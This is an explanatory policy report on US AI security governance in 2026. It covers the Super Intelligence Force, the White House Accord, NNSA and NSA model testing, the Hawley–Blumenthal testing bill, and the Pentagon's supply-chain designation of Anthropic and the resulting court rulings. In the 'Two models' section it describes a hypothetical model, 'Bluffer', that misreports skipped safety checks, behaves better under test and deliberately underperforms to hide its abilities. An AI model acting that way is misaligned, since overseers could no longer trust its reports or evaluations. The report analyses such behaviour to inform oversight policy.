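In early October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

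The Force's mission went beyond security, although an intelligence chief led it. Clayton said it would assess AI's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it until about mid-February 2027 to finish its work. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force had asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could cover misaligned models as well as misused ones, but so far the Force has only commissioned a study of it.

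### The White House Accord

On September 29, days before he announced the Force, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

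- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports.

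The accord covers more than the June order because it includes alignment, but it has less legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does acknowledge that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

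The accord had no deadlines until the Force met the companies on December 3. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

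These dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but they do little to define how thorough an audit must be. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on December 31, meet the deadline and still have no audit a year later. Because each company hires its own auditor, it could also choose a lenient one.

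### Nuclear tests at the Energy Department

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the American nuclear arsenal and works to stop other countries and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons. It has an unusually strong reason to test AI models itself. American law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret, even if a private person works it out independently. An AI company can ask its model how to build a bomb, but without access to secret designs its staff can't tell whether the answer would work.

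Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration in 2024. The agency tested Claude models in a classified setting, then gave the company a list of warning signs it could use outside that setting. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that distinguishes dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. Anthropic could not easily have built this safeguard alone, and the agency was able to help without revealing its secrets.

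In November 2024 Biden's Commerce Department announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate AI testing across the government. The US AI Safety Institute chaired it, and its members came from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services departments, including the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. They were to share expertise and test models for nuclear, biological, chemical, cyber and military risks.

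Under that design, a civilian office coordinated the testing, and security agencies supplied knowledge it lacked. In the June 2026 order, Trump gave the NSA the lead and the Commerce Department a consulting role. The weakened US institute would now struggle to coordinate agencies many times its size.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to make testing compulsory. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced on September 29, 2025, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. The program would cover AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's 2023 order.

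Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would offer classified tests, try to break the models' safeguards and give each developer a report.

The bill directly addresses misalignment by requiring the department to test for incidents such as loss of control and "scheming", in which a system hides its real abilities or aims from the people responsible for it. The department must also test for the use of AI as a weapon by foreign enemies and for threats to infrastructure, civil liberties and the labor market. The sponsors' list thus combines security and safety framings.

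The bill says developers must take part in the tests before releasing a model, but it does not require the model to pass. A developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The department would have about a year to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, which could then decide whether to add a power to block releases.

The bill has not become law, despite sponsors from both parties, classified testing and a security department. Like other pending bills, it will lapse in January 2027. It would impose a duty on powerful companies, and Trump has explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing under his own program. Public opinion may be less of an obstacle, since participants in Engagious's tests liked the idea. Even if Congress passed a new version, the testing program would end after seven years unless lawmakers renewed it.

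### Two models under each scheme

The programs differ most in which models they would catch. Suppose a company has built two.

Locksmith can break into well-defended networks and scores 90 on the NSA's tests. It follows instructions, stays within its assigned systems and reports its own mistakes. Bluffer is mediocre at hacking and scores 40. It reports to its developers that it ran safety checks it actually skipped, and it behaves better when it detects a test. The threshold is again 70, an invented figure. The company trained each model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

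| Scheme | Locksmith | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Caught, if the company volunteers it | Missed, because its score is too low |
| NNSA nuclear tests | Missed, unless it also helps with nuclear weapons | Missed, unless it also helps with nuclear weapons |
| White House Accord | Caught, if the company monitors its hacking ability | Caught only if the company's own controls detect the deception |
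| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Caught, because testing is compulsory | Tested, and caught if the tests expose the deception |

Identifying Locksmith is useful even though it behaves well, because criminals could steal it or trick it into helping them. The June order sensibly addresses this danger by giving defenders a head start. But an agency that tests only for hacking ability has no reason to examine Bluffer, which might later write code for a hospital or help train the company's next model.

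The order has another weakness if a model can hide its abilities. Suppose Bluffer could score 80 but deliberately fails enough exercises to score 40. The NSA would then miss the dangerous hacking ability it was testing for. So even an agency interested only in cyberattacks needs to test for deception.

The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold also has gaps. The bill would not cover Bluffer if the company had trained it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Training computation is easy to measure and hard for a model to fake, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is.

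### What the security agencies bring

The most obvious benefit of testing AI in these agencies is that their staff have security clearances. Staff who know which weaknesses foreign hackers are exploiting can write more realistic tests than people who rely on public information. The Energy Department's laboratories also have powerful computers and decades of experience handling dangerous material.

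Money is also less of a problem. The NNSA receives more than $20 billion a year, compared with $10 million for the US institute. Most of the NNSA's money goes to nuclear weapons, but a $10 million test program would take less than 0.05 percent of its budget.

The NNSA also seems better protected from cuts. In February 2025, during Trump's cuts to the federal workforce, officials dismissed as many as 350 of its employees, then reversed nearly all the dismissals within days. They did not do the same for the cybersecurity agency. Both agencies had a security label, so the NNSA's role in nuclear weapons probably explains more of the difference. An AI testing team inside the NNSA might share that protection, or managers might cut it early to protect the weapons work.

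The NSA is large and permanent too, but the June order gives the decisive judgment to its director, whom a president can replace. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh as director in April 2025 without giving a public reason. No new president has taken office since the testing program began, so it is not yet known whether the program would survive a change of president.

### Agencies that want to use what they test

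The NSA defends American computer networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws threatens the networks the agency defends, but it also helps the agency's own hackers. NSA staff testing a model might find a flaw that they would rather exploit than report. Trump's order also creates a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, but it does not require the NSA to share flaws found in model tests with the clearinghouse.

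The agency's record on encryption shows why outsiders might worry. In two cases, they had to judge its advice without knowing its reasons. In the 1970s, it secretly helped strengthen a public encryption standard against a form of attack that academic researchers had not yet discovered. Three decades later, it promoted a random number generator for encryption that many experts came to believe it had deliberately weakened. NIST, which had approved the generator as a standard, withdrew it in 2014.

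Moving the tests to the Energy Department would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, the department is building an AI platform to speed up scientific research, so it also has a stake in rapid progress.

Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1975, after years of complaints that promotion came first, Congress split it up. An independent commission took over safety, and the development work went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department two years later. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give a safety job to the department that inherited the development work, after Congress had separated that work from reactor regulation. The bill partly answers this objection by calling for independent assessments where feasible.

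### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute distinguish measuring a risk from deciding how much of it people should have to bear. That decision sets a risk threshold, the level of danger above which someone must act. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have taken over the decision, citing an arms race with China and speculative catastrophes to justify adopting military AI faster and with weaker safeguards.

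Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should only estimate the harm, and that elected officials and regulators should decide what was acceptable, taking public attitudes into account. He proposed and published numbers for nuclear power that people could dispute: an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life, and a design target far below it.

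Starr also saw that adding up harm ignores how it is distributed among people. A year of disability for one person and a day of disability for each of 365 people add up to the same total, but most people think the first is worse. Starr believed that military organizations and autocratic governments gave too little weight to such individual losses, and Khlaaf and West see the same tendency in the push for military AI. They add that weaker military standards can spread to civilian systems, because engineers in each field borrow from the other.

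Later events partly support the paper, including Hegseth's memo favoring speed over perfect alignment and Trump's NSPM-11, which removed Biden's checks on high-impact uses. The doubts it raises about how well AI works are less convincing now that models can break into real networks. But a powerful system that sometimes attacks the wrong target needs a strict threshold even more than a weak system does.

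The paper's history also complicates its argument. Starr developed his thresholds during a nuclear arms race, so rivalry alone does not force a country to lower its standards. And the criticism fits companies that sell AI to the military better than it fits safety advocates who want to slow AI development.

The NSA's hacking threshold determines which models officials examine, not how much danger they would accept from one, so it does not answer Starr's question. Under his division of labor, the NSA and the NNSA could secretly measure what models can do, while Congress or a civilian regulator set public limits and decided what should happen when a model exceeded them.

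## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The argument over who should set limits on military AI reached the courts in March 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security under two laws Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems.

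### From a contract to an ultimatum

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited autonomous killing and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce those terms.

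In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

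Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. The next day his undersecretary Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, wrote that they were "very close".

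### What the two laws allow

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which differ in whom they cover and which court can review a designation.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
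| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the only court allowed to review it |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful | Lawful |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A designation lets the Pentagon keep the company's products out of its sensitive systems, including products supplied through other contractors. Neither law authorizes the wider boycott that Hegseth announced, as government lawyers later conceded.

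The commercial damage can spread much further than the legal ban. A contractor that uses Claude for both a weapons project and its office work may find it simpler to drop Claude entirely. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. The company estimated that the full restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, including at least half of what it earned from defense contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been testing Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders, but it is unclear whether the orders covered those tests.

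Companies can challenge a designation, but judges usually defer to officials on national security. Officials have secret information and military expertise that courts lack, and a mistaken court order could cost lives. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing "during an active military conflict". A supplier has difficulty overcoming this deference when the alleged risk is a prediction, because it cannot prove what it would do in a future war.

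### The California ruling

In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in her California case. The administration then allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

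Much of Lin's evidence came from the government. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute became public. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic.

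Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before installing it. Government lawyers stopped defending the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Yet by April, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports Lin cited.

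Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She read it as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could penalize criticism so broadly. At a hearing she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

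### The appeals court ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Lin had treated the same dispute as minor because Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

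The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product under Section 4713 without a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic's inability to change installed models did not help its case, because the Pentagon would need newer versions and Anthropic would train each one.

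On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, regardless of what the company said about AI regulation. This finding conflicts with Lin's view of the Pentagon's motive, but the majority had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower statute.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and argued that it therefore means deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

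Under the majority's reasoning, a common AI safety practice could count as manipulation. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, so the definition could fit almost any of these companies. The defense secretary would still have to find that excluding a particular company was necessary, but courts would defer to him on that too.

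Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The designation stands until the court acts on the request, which was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

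### New terms for every supplier

In June 2026, two days after the Pentagon refused to reconsider the designation, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the security agencies. It directs the agencies to write contracts so that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on, or prevent its use, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Nguyen, in his article with Horowitz, explains that a company may still make such changes with the government's knowledge and approval.

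A commander has good reason to want this clause, since a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle would be dangerous whatever its motives. But the clause also limits a safety measure, because a developer that discovered after delivery that its model was misaligned would need official permission to shut it down or replace it. Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill would require nearly the opposite.

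NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Those policies include removing barriers to AI adoption, so officials might apply the clause to a company that repeatedly refused uses it considered unsafe. Agencies can end a contract for default, which treats the company as having broken it, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Either way, losing a contract is a much milder penalty than a designation, because with a designation the government tells the company's other customers that it considers the company a threat.

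Nguyen and Horowitz disagree mainly about what the memorandum leaves open. Nguyen distinguishes between who controls an installed system and what the government may lawfully do with it. The new clauses give the government control, but he thinks Congress should decide which uses are lawful because the executive branch should not do so alone. Horowitz doubts that this White House will follow its own accountability rules and wants Congress to closely monitor security uses of AI. He also asks what the country gains by depriving itself of one of the leading AI companies.

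### The case for each side

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can elect and remove the president and members of Congress, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic. If every supplier added its own restrictions to those in law, private executives would be making military policy. Anthropic's limits could also cause serious practical problems. Michael said Anthropic's negotiators told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of them. An officer responding to an attack may not have time to make that call.

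Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. But he objected, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. According to Lawfare, officials also feared that Claude might contain undisclosed restrictions reflecting Anthropic's moral views. A model that unexpectedly refused an order could endanger soldiers even if its developer meant well.

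These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The same reasons give less support for calling Anthropic a security threat, since the Pentagon could have accepted his offer to help with the transition. The best argument for the designation is that canceling Anthropic's contracts alone would have left Claude in other contractors' products. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each use.

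The demand for "all lawful uses" also gives the government more freedom than it may seem to, because the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is its own Directive 3000.09, which it can rewrite. Nguyen's proposal would meet the demand for democratic control without leaving the military to set its own limits.

Critics say the Pentagon punished a developer for having any limits at all. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a defense against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors. A developer that restricts military use now risks losing private customers as well as a government contract. It can also expect a competitor to take its place. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break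 with Anthropic.

The punishment has been far from complete. Klare wrote in September that many federal agencies were still using Claude in some way. Four days after the appeals ruling, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord with Trump. But Anthropic could afford to fight two lawsuits and had a model the government badly wanted, whereas a smaller company might have given in.

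### What the next president inherits

Congress passed both supply-chain laws for reasons few people in either party would dispute. A 2012 Pentagon instruction on the older law described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Both laws have outlasted changes in the party in power, as advocates of security framing would expect. But Hegseth used them against an American company in a contract dispute, and their wording supported his action well enough for him to win one of the two cases.

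The use of the Defense Production Act changed even more sharply. In 2023, Biden used it to impose reporting duties on AI developers. Little more than two years later, Hegseth threatened to use it to remove a developer's safety limits. Biden did not create that power, and his restraint in using it did not bind his successor.

A security framing encourages this kind of reversal because it justifies broad definitions, quick action and deference from judges. Presidents have used similar discretion to loosen controls on chip sales. Advocates who want a new power to exclude dangerous AI models from government systems should therefore consider how it would be used by an official who sees refusals as the danger. A later president from either party could use the D.C. Circuit's reading against a company with unwelcome political views.

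Careful drafting can reduce the risk. Section 3252's reference to an "adversary" helped Anthropic in California, while "any person" in Section 4713 helped the government in Washington. The judges also disagreed about why officials had acted, so the wording is only part of the explanation. A new law could require evidence of hostile intent before officials exclude a supplier, give the supplier a chance to respond first, and protect developers who openly decline particular uses. Congress could add the same protections to the 2018 act, but a president who wanted to keep this discretion could veto the change.
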